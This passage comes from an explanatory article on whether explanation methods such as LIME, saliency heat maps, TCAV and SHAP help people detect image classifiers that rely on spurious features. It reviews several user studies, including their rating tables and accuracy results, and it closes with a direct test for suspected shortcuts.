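| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants didn't firmly reject the network that relied on backgrounds, and that some would still have recommended it. Participants rejected the other faulty networks mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely cited the heat maps.

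Still, a drop from 4 to 2 is considerable, and most participants said that the heat maps for this network didn't highlight what they expected. We can't tell how much the heat maps contributed to the drop, because there was no group without them and people could see for themselves that every pug stood on a highway. According to the paper, participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the breeds. Someone who can't judge the prediction, such as a layperson looking at an X-ray, might pay more attention to the explanation.

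An earlier experiment, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), gave a more discouraging result. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps, which are heat maps of the important pixels, for networks whose behaviour the researchers roughly knew. Each worker saw four images with their maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the network. Workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

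### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied faults that the user doesn't suspect. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They tested four gradient methods, but again not LIME.

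The heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the heat maps' similarity to a map showing only the tag was 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty network and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about which network they had.

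LIME may do better on this point. Hiding a tag that the network ignores shouldn't change the score, so the tag's coefficient should be near zero, unless the fill that replaces it changes the score. But LIME can't highlight a tag in a picture that doesn't contain one, and a blurred background has no super-pixel of its own. Small signs can also get lost in the segmentation, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* found with identification codes.

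The paper also reports a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some heard in advance that the network might rely on a telltale sign. They rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5, as in the earlier study, but with an added condition that had no explanations. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", affects the prediction. Influence functions identify the training images that affected the prediction most. The table gives median ratings.

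| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led people to reject the faulty network when they had no warning, and only TCAV did when they were warned. The heat maps had some effect, since people rated the faulty network 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without any explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could easily release a classifier that its testers feel neutral about.

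*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues against the general conclusion, saying that some explanation methods may be effective even when the fault is unknown. It proposes a way to score very different kinds of explanation on the same scale. However, such a score measures what the explanations contain, and a person still has to notice it.

### Whether people decide better

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (2021) tested LIME itself with 60 laypeople from a university, who judged whether images from a camera that travels through the gut showed bleeding. The network being explained was 98.58% accurate on its validation images, so the study did not test whether explanations expose a faulty classifier.

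Each participant learned from four examples, judged 16 images without help, and then judged the same 16 with explanations. They saw the highlighted regions but not the network's answer. Twenty people saw explanations from LIME (2,500 masked images and K = 10), twenty from SHAP, and twenty from CIU, the method based on the highest and lowest scores.

| Method | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | p-value |
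|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 13.95 | 14.15 | 0.738 |
| SHAP | 14.05 | 13.40 | 0.464 |
| CIU | 14.30 | 14.90 | 0.158 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so the results don't support the paper's suggestion that people decide better with explanations. For LIME, the gain is a fifth of an image out of 16 on average. Even that could come from practice, because everyone saw the images without explanations first.

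The study doesn't show that LIME is useless either. People already got 87% right on their own, which left room for only two more correct answers. Based on the p-value, the results are compatible with anything from about one fewer correct answer to about one more. Doctors facing harder images might benefit more or be misled more.

In the last part, participants saw 12 new images and judged whether each explanation was correct. Five of the explanations were wrong. The LIME group got 8.85 right on average and the CIU group 10.25. Someone who called every explanation correct would have got 7, so the LIME group caught some of the wrong explanations but missed many. Sixteen of the 20 people in the LIME group said they understood the explanations.

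### Better comparisons

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) returned to wolves and huskies with a design that fixed some of the original's weaknesses. Participants studied a few images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then guessed its predictions on new images without explanations. Anyone who had understood that the classifier labels snowy images "wolf" should have been able to predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that half of the test predictions were wrong, so participants could not do well just by naming the animal.

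One comparison group saw no explanations, and the other saw uninformative ones. The second group shows whether people do better merely because an extra picture makes them pay more attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes a similar study with five training images and seven test images, reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's output. A study that compared LIME only with uninformative explanations could therefore make LIME look helpful even if it was no better than having no explanation.

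*VisionLogic* (2025) used this design for explanations based on visual concepts, with wolves and huskies, otters and beavers, and two kinds of fox. In one of its comparisons, people shown explanations from even the best method did not quite match the score of people shown none. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 crowd workers to judge written reports about classifiers trained with and without gender bias. Including the unbiased classifiers was useful because it lets researchers count false alarms. Neither study included LIME, so neither shows how much of the effect in the original wolf experiment came from the highlighted super-pixels.

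### Testing a suspicion directly

A user who sees snow highlighted may suspect that the classifier relies on it, and can test this on the classifier without further explanations. Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2022 to confirm that their planted faults had worked. They took images that lacked the telltale sign and that the network did not assign to the affected class, added the sign, and measured the fraction that the network then assigned to that class. If adding a hospital tag to 200 X-rays makes the network assign 180 of them to the affected class, the score is 0.9. They treated a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1.

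For the wolf classifier, the user could paste huskies onto snow and count how many it then labels as wolves. Pasting the same huskies onto grass would show whether the pasting itself confuses the classifier. This test takes a few dozen classifier runs, far fewer than one LIME explanation needs, and measures the fault directly.

The test is also worth doing when the explanations look reassuring, because a developer can build a classifier that makes explanations of this kind misleading. But the test only works for a feature that someone has thought of, and an explanation can help people think of one.
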